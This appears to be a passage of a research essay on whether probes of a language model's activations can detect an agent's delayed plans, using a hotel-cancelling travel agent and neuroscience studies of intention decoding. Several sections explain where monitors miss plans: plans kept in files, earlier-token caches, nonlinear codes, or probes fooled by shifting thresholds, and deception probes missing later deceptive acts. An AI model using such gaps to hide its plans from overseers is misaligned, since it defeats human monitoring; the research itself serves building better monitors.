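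In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 100 − 40 = 60 relative to leaving it alone. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 100 and he would have no reason to start a fire, so he intends to get the insurance money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still prefer the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

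In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. Leaving aside some details about chance, the agent intends the outcomes in Y if for some π′

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. E stands for the expected value. For the insurance the condition is 60 ≤ 100, which holds. For the car it is 60 ≤ 0, which doesn't. The requirement that no smaller set will do prevents the car from counting as intended just because someone lists it together with the insurance.

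Researchers rarely know an AI system's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intention, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to bring an ambulance.

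The test can identify the wrong intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." It probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

The definition doesn't distinguish near intentions from far ones. Ward and colleagues cover a single decision and explicitly set aside intentions for the future, so the definition always concerns the reason for an act the agent is performing. The intended outcome can be far away, as with a robot that buys beans and resists being switched off so that it can eventually deliver coffee, but an outcome twelve steps away counts the same as an immediate one.

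This definition leaves out the travel program's plan. When the program compares room prices at step 6, it isn't doing so in order to cancel the old hotel. If the old booking were certain to be cancelled anyway, the program would have even more reason to look for a room. Yet it may already intend to cancel at step 12. The definition can be applied to the whole run as one choice of policy, but that erases the difference between a program that has the plan from step 2 and one that forms it at step 11.

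### Where the plan could be

*Intention Collapse* (2026) defines a language model's intention state as a combination of its weights, stored activations, retrieved memories and control signals before it writes anything. A probe reads activations at particular positions, so whether it can detect a plan depends heavily on which of these contains the plan.

**The weights.** Training sets a model's weights, and they normally stay the same throughout a run. They can contain a standing disposition, such as cancelling any refundable booking when a cheaper room appears. Chalmers locates dispositional attitudes like this one in the weights, and attitudes that are active at a given moment in the activations. A probe at the current token might detect nothing until a cheaper room activates the disposition. It would also be hard to train, because every trip uses the same weights and so none can serve as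 an example of a program without the disposition. (Some early-warning monitors look for dormant behaviour of this kind.)

The weights can't contain the whole plan, because training ended before this user booked this hotel. A 2026 proposal for a science of model intentions makes a related distinction between "intentions", the local objectives a model pursues in one episode, and "motivational structure", the more lasting drives, values and priorities behind them. In these terms, a general tendency to save money is part of the program's motivational structure, and the plan to cancel the Lisbon hotel is an intention. A probe that responds to the general tendency could score high on every trip, including trips where the program has no plan to cancel.

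A plan could be stored in the **activations at the current token**. If the agent is using the plan to choose its next words, a probe has a good chance of detecting it there. But the plan to cancel the hotel is of little use for filling in the departure date of a flight search, so a low score at that point doesn't show that the agent has dropped the plan. It is better to probe when the agent decides what to do next, although the plan may not affect that decision either.

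**Stored activations of earlier tokens.** As a transformer runs, the software usually saves two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention component. At the current token, the component computes a third vector, the query, compares it with all the keys, and mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The agent could compute a plan at step 2, leave it in the vectors saved for those tokens, and not retrieve it until step 12. At step 7, a probe that reads only the current token's activations would miss the plan, even though it is still stored and available.

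A probe that scanned all earlier tokens might find the plan, but it would need more computation and have more chances of a false alarm. Its output also wouldn't reliably show whether the plan was still in force, because later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens in a standard language model. If the user writes at step 8 to keep the hotel booking, the vectors from step 2 still contain the plan to cancel it.

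A distal intention could be stored in the agent's written reasoning. The agent may write, "If I find somewhere cheaper, I'll cancel the hotel," which a person can read without a probe. A probe at the current token can detect the plan only if the model has drawn on that sentence, and a high score may mean that the model is processing the sentence but no longer intends to act on it. Chalmers points out that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model and probably leaves out important attitudes. If the harness deletes old reasoning to save space, the saved vectors for those tokens are lost too.

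**Files and to-do lists.** The agent may save "cancel old hotel once new room is confirmed" in a file. If the transcript still includes the step where it wrote the file, the plan is also in the text and possibly in the stored activations. If the harness has since started a new session, the plan may be only in the file. If so, no probe could read the plan from the activations until the agent opened the file, though one might detect that the agent was going to check its list.

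### To-do lists and human reminders

People also store plans outside their heads, which psychologists call intention offloading. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) studied this with 100 people recruited online. On each of 20 trials, they had to drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order, but remember to drag one or three of them to a different side instead. They could set a reminder by moving those circles towards the correct side at the start of the trial. Half the participants also had to answer an arithmetic question partway through each trial.

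People set more reminders when they had three circles to remember, and the group with arithmetic questions set more than the group without. Both groups got more than 88% of the special circles right in each condition and didn't differ significantly. Gilbert then repeated the task with 100 new participants who couldn't move a circle before its turn. This time the arithmetic questions reduced accuracy, which suggests that the reminders had protected people against the interruptions.

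A participant who has moved circle 7 towards the left no longer needs to remember where it goes, but still has to notice its position when its turn comes. There is some evidence that the brain also separates remembering what to do from remembering that something needs doing. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on offloading, describes a brain-imaging study by Landsiedel and Gilbert. Activity in one region, which earlier work had linked to the content of an intention, fell while people remembered what to do, and fell less when they had set reminders. Activity in another region, which may track that something needs doing, rose about as much with reminders as without. These are changes in overall activity, so they don't show that a decoder could no longer read the content once a reminder is set.

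If something similar happened in agents, a probe at step 7 might detect that a task was pending but not which one. Language models are built very differently from brains, so this is only a possibility to test. The review also reports that people were much more likely to set reminders for intentions that carried a larger reward. An agent with the same habit would store its most important plans in files, where a probe is least likely to find them but anyone with access could read them.

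Researchers could test how much the program relies on its list by deleting the hotel item at step 7. If the program still cancels at step 12, either the plan was also stored somewhere else or the program worked it out again.

### Plans that the program works out again

A standard transformer carries no hidden memory from one step to the next. Its stored activations save time, but the software could discard them and recompute them from the transcript with only small rounding differences. Two runs of the same model with exactly the same transcript, including the reasoning, therefore either have the same plan or both have none. They can differ only through later text, if the software samples different words or a tool returns a different result.

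The program can reach the cancellation in two ways. It can form the plan at step 2 and retrieve it at step 12, or it can draw the same conclusion several times from the same facts: the user wants to save money, the booking is refundable, and cheaper rooms may exist. In the second case, no single internal state lasts from step 2 to step 12. The program may have a plan at step 2 and an identical one at step 6, but the later plan doesn't come from the earlier one, and at step 7, while the program is filling in flight dates, its activations may contain no such plan.

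A probe would then give high scores at some steps and low scores at others, even if the program always cancelled in the end. Retraining the probe on step 2 might not help much, since the new probe could learn to detect the thrifty user and the refundable booking instead of the plan. To find out whether the program uses the stored plan or works it out again from the facts, researchers could delete the sentence that states the plan, keep the facts that support it, and recompute the activations. If the program cancels just as often, it doesn't need the stored plan.

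If an intention must be a lasting internal state, a program of the second kind has no distal intention, only a series of similar conclusions. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and the later Davidson, hold instead that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. If the program asks about the refund deadline, turns down a prepaid transfer to the old hotel and cancels once it has a cheaper room, an interpretationist can say that it intended to cancel all along. Gilbert writes that when people use reminders, their intentions are represented in a system that includes physical objects and other people as well as their own brains. In this sense, the program and its transcript could also have a lasting intention, even if the activations don't.

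The two kinds of program might still behave differently when the reasons for the plan weaken. Suppose the saving on a new room falls from €60 to €10 at step 8. A program that replans from scratch may drop the plan as soon as the saving no longer seems worth the trouble. One that is committed in Bratman's sense would tend to keep the plan unless the change were large enough to make it reconsider.

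## When a decoder of the next act must fail on a plan, and when it can succeed

Even if the travel program forms its plan at step 2 and keeps it until step 12, a decoder of the next act may be unable to detect it. Suppose one plan is to search for flights (A) and then cancel the hotel (B), and another is to search for flights and then book a museum tour (C). Just before the flight search, the next act is A under both plans. A perfect decoder's output depends only on the next act, so it is the same for both. Its AUROC for telling the plans apart is exactly 0.5, and more training data can't improve it.

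The argument about a shared first step applies to every step until the plans diverge. If two plans share their first ten steps, a perfect decoder can't tell them apart until just before the eleventh, one step earlier than someone reading the log could. Researchers in automated planning measure how long that reader may have to wait. *Goal Recognition Design* defines "worst case distinctiveness" as the longest stretch of an optimal path that an agent can follow before its goal becomes clear. In an example from *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), the paths to different goals start out the same, and the goal becomes clear only when the agent turns left or right.

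By this argument, a perfect decoder of the next act can't distinguish two plans while their next acts are the same. The plan may still be present in the activations, and a real probe may score the two plans differently. A probe's score, w·h + b, is continuous, so two activation vectors that lead to the same next act can have different scores.

Networks trained only to predict the next token can still keep information about later tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first is, but the first changes how the third depends on the second. An ideal predictor of this process moves between 36 states of belief, many of which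 imply the same odds for the next bit. Distances between these states in the transformer's activations closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This structure appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. The last layer, which directly produces the output, did not preserve it, so that layer may be a poor place to look for an agent's plan.

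A probe that picks up some of this leftover information makes errors about the next act as a result. Suppose a cancellation probe's average score is 3 when a cancellation is due now, 1 when the program plans one for later and 0 when it plans none, with random variation of standard deviation 1 around each average. With a threshold of 2, the probe catches 84% of imminent cancellations. It also fires on 16% of the steps with a cancellation planned for later, and on 2% of the steps with none planned. Someone who wants a next-act decoder will try to remove the 16% as mistakes, but they are also evidence of the plan. The probe's scores distinguish "later" from "never" with an AUROC of 0.76. Improving the decoder's predictions of the next act could therefore make it worse at detecting plans.

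### How much a frozen linear probe keeps

For a linear probe, the strength of the leftover signal depends mostly on the angle between the frozen probe's weights, w, and a direction u. This direction runs from the average activation vector of trips without the plan at step 2 to the average of trips with it. Suppose the two averages are 3 apart, and individual trips are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. We can rescale w to length 1 without changing how the probe ranks trips.

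The average scores of the two groups then differ by 3(w·u) = 3c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the plan's. The scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, so d', the difference between the averages divided by that standard deviation, is also 3c.

To get the AUROC, pick one trip with the plan and one without, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is 3c on average. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The probability that it is above zero is

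AUROC = Φ(d'/√2) = Φ(3c/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Cosine c | Angle | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

So a probe can point 60 degrees away from the plan's direction and still rank most pairs correctly. Tsatsos (2026) tested a smaller rotation in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models later trained on another model's reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by at most about 0.01. By the geometry above, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. These rotations were between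 models, so they don't show how far a direction turns between step 2 and step 12 of a run.

At the other end of the table, a cosine of 0.1 can be strong evidence that two directions are related, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. But a cosine of 0.1 can still be of almost no practical use. A negative cosine gives an AUROC below 0.5, which means the probe tends to give trips with the plan lower scores than trips without it.

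Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the plain cosine can be misleading. d' is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction. At c = 0.1 the difference is 0.3, but if the standard deviation is only 0.1, d' is 3 and the AUROC is 0.98. At c = 0.5, a standard deviation of 5 lowers the AUROC to 0.58.

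Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore compare probes with a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the new data vary more:

c_Σ = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv)).

Here w is the old probe, v is a probe trained on the new data, and the matrix Σ describes how the new data vary. Across three models and 24 datasets, this weighted cosine predicted how well probes transfer, with an R² of at least 0.93, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine. But computing v requires labelled examples from the new task, and a researcher who has labelled plans at step 2 can measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe failed than for avoiding labelling.

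### Why the alarm may need a new threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all rise or fall by the same amount, but the share of scores above a fixed threshold can change. Suppose that at step 12 the scores average 3 with a cancellation and 0 without, and that an alarm set at 1.5 catches 93% of the cancellations. At step 2, the probe's direction fits the plan perfectly, but every score is 2 lower because the transcript is shorter. The AUROC is still 0.98, but the alarm catches only 31% of the plans. If every score were 2 higher instead, the alarm would fire on 69% of the trips without a plan.

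Tsatsos found a shift of this kind between two collections of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other, which had lower scores. The ranking was also worse there, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, so the threshold wasn't the only problem.

One remedy is to move the threshold to the midpoint between the two groups at the new step. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) assume this correction in *How are linear representations learned?* when they derive the error of a probe trained to tell squares from circles on red shapes and tested on blue ones. With the numbers used here, their formula gives an error rate of Φ(−1.5c), which is 7% at c = 1 and 23% at c = 0.5.

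Finding the midpoint requires examples with the plan, which may not exist. If plans of the relevant kind are rare, researchers can instead collect ordinary runs and choose a separate threshold for each step that gives a false-alarm rate of, say, 1%. This controls false alarms but not misses. Such a threshold catches 75% of the plans at c = 1 but only 20% at c = 0.5, even though the AUROC at c = 0.5 is a respectable 0.86.

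### Training at one step and testing at another

Neuroscientists have a standard test of whether a code stays the same over time, described in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014). They train a separate decoder at each moment t and test it at every moment t'. The results form a grid, the temporal generalisation matrix, with a row for each training time and a column for each test time. King and Dehaene recommend AUROC over accuracy because a decoder may put every trial in the same class at a new time while still ranking the trials well.

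A matrix for the travel program could use several hundred trips, about half of which end in a cancellation at step 12. Each trip has the same label at every step, based on whether it ends in that cancellation. The researcher saves the activations at the same kind of position in each step, such as the last token before the tool call, and trains one probe per step. She tests each probe on held-out trips at all 12 steps, which fills 144 cells. The diagonal shows how well a probe retrained for each step works at that step. The row for step 12 shows how well a probe trained at the moment of the act works at earlier steps. *Decoding Parametric Grip‐Force Anticipation From fMRI Data* uses the same design for people, training on brain activity during a grip and testing on the delay before it.

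| Where the AUROC is high | What it suggests | A probe trained at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| In a whole square of cells | The code is stable | Works at earlier steps |
| Only near the diagonal | The code keeps changing | Fails early, though retraining works |
| Near the diagonal and in patches away from it | An earlier code comes back | May work at some earlier steps |

King and Dehaene's simulations of these three cases have the same diagonal, so a researcher who only retrains at each step can't tell them apart. Cells below 0.5 suggest that the code has reversed.

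Two responses to sound produced very different matrices. In one of King and Dehaene's examples, people heard four identical tones and then either the same tone again or a different one. Decoders could distinguish the two cases from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last tone, but each decoder worked only briefly, so the matrix showed a narrow diagonal. When people heard rare and frequent melodies, the late response produced a square. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* describes a mixed case. Decoders of the object a person was viewing did best at around 120 and 200 milliseconds and did not transfer between those times, but there was some evidence that the earlier code returned after 350 milliseconds.

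*The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* explains how to interpret a failed cell. If two decoders each work at their own time but not at the other's, different populations of neurons are probably active. For an agent, this pattern would suggest that the plan lies along different directions at the two steps. If one decoder fails even at its own step, the plan may be absent there or the signal too weak. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* provides a summary measure that compares how long each decoder keeps working with how long the diagonal stays above chance. If the hotel plan is readable from step 2 to step 12 but each probe works for only three steps, the code must be changing during that period.

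The matrix doesn't have to be symmetrical. In King and Dehaene's simulation of a slowly growing signal, decoders trained on the strong signal did better on the weak one than the other way round. If the plan's signal is strongest just before the act, this asymmetry should favour time transfer. The matrix will be blurred if the plan forms at different steps on different trips. If cancellations also come at different steps, it makes more sense to count steps backwards from the act.

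The test in the step 12 row is also easier than a real test of a next-act decoder. All its training examples come from step 12, so the probe can't score well by detecting that the run is nearly over. A normal next-act decoder also trains on steps 2 to 11 of the same trips, labelled "no cancellation". Researchers should therefore add a row for the decoder they plan to use.

### What helps transfer and what prevents it

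Time transfer is easiest if one feature represents an act no matter when the agent will perform it. Training on the next act can teach a probe not to use such a feature, but this need not happen if the network represents "cancel the hotel" and "the moment has come" separately. A linear probe can only add the two together. If each adds 1 to the score and the threshold is 1.5, the probe fires only when both are present. At step 2, the moment has not come in any trip, so trips with the plan score 1 and trips without it score 0, and the probe still ranks trips with the plan higher. If the network also has a separate feature for "cancel now", the probe may rely on that alone and miss the plan.

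*Fresh in memory* (2025) shows that a model can use roughly the same direction for the same information at different positions in a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages and trained probes to distinguish material from the first and last stages. Probes from different token positions had cosine similarities well away from zero, even across separate training runs. But these probes read information about the model's past training, which may behave differently from a plan.

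A shared feature is less useful for detecting the order of planned acts, because "book, then cancel" and "cancel, then book" would activate the same two features. A researcher might still be able to infer the order by comparing the scores of a booking probe and a cancellation probe, if the feature for the earlier act is more active.

A network could instead use **a separate direction for each act at each position in a sequence**, such as one for "cancel next" and another for "cancel in two steps". There is some evidence that brains do this. With 20 tools and ten positions, the network would need 200 directions, and a decoder of the next act would cover only 20 of them. If the others are at right angles to those 20, the frozen decoder's AUROC at longer horizons is 0.5. Retraining would make the order of the acts easy to decode, but the researcher would need examples for every position.

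Transfer can also succeed occasionally if **the agent reactivates the plan** when it chooses its next step. A monitor could keep the highest score so far, so that one reactivation is enough to trigger an alarm. But the highest score tends to rise as more scores are taken, even in a harmless run. For independent standard normal scores, the highest of 10 averages about 1.5 and the highest of 100 about 2.5. The alarm threshold therefore has to be based on the highest scores from whole harmless runs.

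**A general label**, such as "deceiving", may cover the early steps of a plan as well as the last one. If the agent hides its reasons at step 3 and sends a false message at step 12, both acts are deceptive, so a probe for deception could fire at step 3 without representing the later message. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how general such labels are inside language models. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic and fiction. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55 (0.5 is chance), on lies told to agree with the user and on a task where the model had to play a dishonest person, so true statements broke the user's expectations. A probe trained on the role-playing task scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a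 shared direction existed even though most single datasets were a poor way to find it.

This is encouraging for monitors that use broad labels, provided the training examples are varied enough. But transfer from one kind of falsehood to another doesn't show that a probe can transfer from acts to intentions. If the program plans to deceive someone at step 12 and does nothing deceptive before then, a deception probe may have nothing to detect at step 3.

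**A nonlinear code** hides a plan from every linear probe, even a retrained one. Suppose two numbers in the activations are each 1 or −1, and the program plans to cancel when they match. The plan is then present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and any weighted sum of the two numbers gives an AUROC of 0.5. Their product separates the groups perfectly. Tsatsos notes that linear probes on one layer can also miss information that the model spreads over several layers.

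**Signs that the act is near** cause a different kind of failure. By step 12 the program has usually booked a new room, and a probe can predict cancellations quite well by detecting the booking confirmation. At step 2 there is no confirmation yet, so the probe gives a low score whether or not the plan exists. Features of the situation, such as a thrifty user and a refundable booking, can raise the score when there is no plan. Tsatsos's probes had a similar weakness and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

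Researchers can check whether a probe only detects how far along the agent is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for this. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in, and earlier states work more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but destroys any finer pattern. The real probes beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For the travel program, the researcher would shuffle the cancellation labels among trips at each step.

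### Decoders that do the planning themselves

A larger decoder can handle nonlinear codes and changing directions, but it may infer the plan itself instead of detecting one the agent has already formed. At step 2, the activations contain a good deal of information about the user's message and the booking. A large network trained to predict step 12 could learn that thrifty users with refundable bookings usually cancel, and it would then predict cancellations before the travel program had considered one. King and Dehaene raise the same concern about the brain's first visual area, which contains all the information needed to identify a face, but not in an easily usable form. A powerful enough decoder could identify faces from activity in that area, but only by doing processing that the brain does later.

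Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the random-label control to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They tested it on probes that label words by part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high score is much weaker evidence about the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), we can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity relied on the relevant structure.

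Selectivity has limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74.48% on random word labels. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone must be responsible for such a score, since the representations may also contain information that helps with the random task. Selectivity has another limit for plans, because random labels measure memorising, but a decoder can work out a plan with a short rule, such as "thrifty and refundable". Even a linear probe can add up those two features, and it may still score badly on random labels.

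A classifier that sees only the text is a more direct control, provided it is as large as the decoder, but the results can depend on the test set. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on prompts designed to have the same alarming words in both classes, but by as little as 0.03 on other prompts. Researchers can also train the decoder on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. A decoder should also beat a baseline based on simple frequencies. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict the word a model will write several tokens ahead and compares them with a baseline that uses only word frequency. For an agent, the baseline would be how often it uses each tool at each step.

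Another option is not to train a decoder on future acts. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes, without using labels, and measured how much information the codes from before the output carried about the model's later states. In an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. When the model had to find a path through a network of nodes, the information stayed high, and for short paths the codes revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first.

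This removes the risk that a trained decoder solves the task, but it can't fully separate a plan from the facts that lead to one. If the model always outputs the most probable token, the activations before the output determine everything it will write. Without compression, those activations would contain complete information about every later step, whether or not the model had planned any of it. The measured horizon depends partly on what the compression keeps, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only for comparisons within the same setting.

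An agent's mistakes are a better test. King and Dehaene write that a decoder should match the subject's performance and fail on the same trials. Suppose the travel program misreads the refund deadline and decides to keep the hotel room, although cancelling would save money. A decoder that works out the sensible plan from the facts will predict a cancellation, while one that detects the program's own plan will predict that it keeps the room. Researchers should compare the two decoders on cases like this, where the agent's plan differs from the best one, because on other cases they give the same answer.

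## Evidence from brains: decoding present and delayed intentions

For nearly two decades, neuroscientists have decoded people's intentions, including movements they are about to make and tasks they hold in mind for several seconds before starting. A decoder that worked unchanged on both would be a good precedent for time transfer in AI agents. Most of the experiments can't show whether such a decoder exists, because the researchers trained a new one for each period. The few experiments that come closer to testing this give mixed results.

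### Choices about acting now

In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on intentions to act now, without using a decoder. They recorded electrical activity in people's brains while each person watched a clock, decided to flex a wrist, and noted when they felt the urge. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* recounts that people placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential, the slow build-up that Waller assessed as a possible intention, had begun by about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet took the build-up to be an unconscious decision to act.

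The build-up may partly result from how researchers measure it. They align many recordings to the moment of movement and average the activity before it, but they don't look for similar build-ups that weren't followed by movement. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) describes a model by Schurger and colleagues in which brain activity drifts at random and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Averaging the activity before each crossing produces a smooth ramp, even though the person had not decided to move when the ramp began. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with the travel program. If it cancels whenever some randomly drifting quantity gets high enough, a probe that tracks this quantity will show a rising average for several steps before each cancellation. The researcher should also count how often the same rise occurs without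 a cancellation afterward.

Maoz and colleagues tested whether the build-up also comes before choices that matter. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, the participant's key press determined which charity would get $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed. People took an average of 2.33 seconds over the real choices and 0.99 seconds over the meaningless ones. The real choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the meaningless ones, which is about chance.

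Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential in the last half second before the meaningless presses, but none that they could distinguish from zero before the real choices. The pattern was less consistent across individuals. The voltage sloped significantly downwards, as it does in a readiness potential, in 14 of the 18 people before meaningless presses and in 5 before real choices. Thinking time doesn't seem to explain the difference, which remained when the researchers compared the faster half of the group on real choices with the slower half on meaningless ones.

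Both kinds of press were intentional and immediate, so the readiness potential can't be a general sign of a proximal intention. The random-drift model predicts this result, because someone with a reason to prefer one charity doesn't need a chance fluctuation to settle the choice. A decoder trained on the build-up before arbitrary movements would probably miss many things people do for good reasons. A probe trained on an agent's choices between equally good options, such as two rooms at the same price, might have the same weakness.

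The readiness potential also reveals little about which act is coming. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* points out that it could help cause a decision to occur without favouring any particular option. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) therefore gave people two options in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They watched letters that changed twice a second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, on average 21.6 seconds into the trial. They then picked the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. By their own reports, they made 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before pressing.

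Soon and colleagues searched each brain region at each moment for patterns that predicted which button a person would press. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted it seven seconds before the decision. Blood oxygen changes more slowly than neural activity, so the information may have been there up to ten seconds before. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, and they call this region a candidate for where such decisions begin.

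The early predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose the figure was 58%. People might have already chosen a button in 16 trials out of 100, with the decoder getting those right and guessing correctly on half of the other 84, for a total of 16 + 42 = 58. Or they might have chosen in every trial, but the scanner blurred the signal. It might also be that nobody had chosen yet, and the early activity only biased the later choice toward one button by 58 to 42. In that case even a perfect scanner would give 58% accuracy, and there would be no intention to detect. Soon and colleagues ruled out head movements and carryover from the previous trial as explanations, but an early decision and an early bias could still produce the same accuracy.

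Commitment may come much later. Maoz's *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex* reports that recordings from inside the motor cortex reliably reveal a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before the movement. By then, people say they are already aware of their decision.

Soon and colleagues also tried to predict when people would press. Activity in the supplementary motor areas predicted the timing about five seconds ahead, while activity in the frontopolar and parietal regions did so only just before the decision. At the early stage, the regions that carried information about which button people would press were different from those that carried information about when. As noted earlier, this separation favours time transfer, but it does not help a decoder trained on the wrong regions. While people were pressing, their choice could be decoded from the motor cortex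 and the supplementary motor area. A decoder trained on those regions would have had little information about the choice seven seconds earlier.

### Intentions held over a delay

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) asked eight people to choose secretly between adding and subtracting. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared, followed two seconds later by four possible answers. These were the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong answers, so the participant's answer revealed which task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so participants could not prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

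During the delay, a decoder identified the chosen task with 71% accuracy from a region in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Once people started calculating, decoding from this region fell to chance. In a region slightly higher and further back, decoding was at chance during the delay but above chance during the calculation. Haynes and colleagues trained separate decoders for the two periods and did not test either on data from the other period.

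In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes said that stored intentions "need to be copied to a different region to be executed". If so, a decoder trained on the second region while the person calculates would detect nothing there during the delay. A researcher might conclude that the person hadn't chosen a task yet, even though the choice could be decoded from a region less than three centimetres away.

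This result has two weaknesses. Haynes and colleagues couldn't separate the intention from preparation for the button press in activity recorded during the calculation, because the numbers and the answers appeared so close together. The study also had only eight participants, so a result at chance is weak evidence that a region contains no information.

The participants also only had to keep their choice in mind during the delay, whereas the travel program works on other things between steps 2 and 12. A 2011 experiment came closer to that situation. In the scanner, 32 people saw a long series of pictures or words and had to say whether each one matched the item two places back. If an item had a coloured border, they had to press a special button when it appeared again, about 5 to 16 seconds later.

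Decoders trained and tested on the waiting periods could identify whether the person was waiting for a word or a picture. In a version with two special buttons, they could also identify which one the person intended to press. Information about the cue came from different regions than information about the button, and most of these regions were towards the back of the brain. The lateral part of the frontopolar cortex was especially active while people waited, but its activity indicated only that they were holding an intention, not what it was. As in Haynes's experiment, each decoder was tested only on periods for which it had been trained.

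People remembered to press the special button only 67% of the time, but they seem to have been holding some of the intentions they later failed to carry out. Holding an intention slowed their responses on the main task from 842 milliseconds to 873 before a success and 884 before a failure. Labelling the waiting periods by outcome would have missed these intentions, just as it would miss the travel program's plan when no cheaper room turns up.

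How busy people are also affects where researchers can find the intention. *Encoding of Prospective Tasks in the Human Prefrontal Cortex* compared the same delayed intentions over idle and busy delays, using decoders for successive moments. One area, at the front and side of the brain, encoded the intention in both cases. An area nearer the midline did so only when people were busy, and several areas further back did so only when they were idle. A decoder trained on these last areas during quiet waiting would lose track of the intention when the person started working on something else. (The paper and the 2011 experiment both use the name "rostrolateral prefrontal cortex", but for neighbouring areas, so they don't directly contradict each other about its role.)

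The signal can also weaken while the intention remains. In *Cognitive Flexibility Improves Memory for Delayed Intentions*, 28 people in a scanner had to remember to respond to a particular face or scene while doing another task. The decoder's evidence for the right category fell as the other task got harder. The effect was small, with difficulty accounting for about 4% of the variation, but it matters for monitors because an agent's plan score may fall during a demanding step even if the agent still has the plan.

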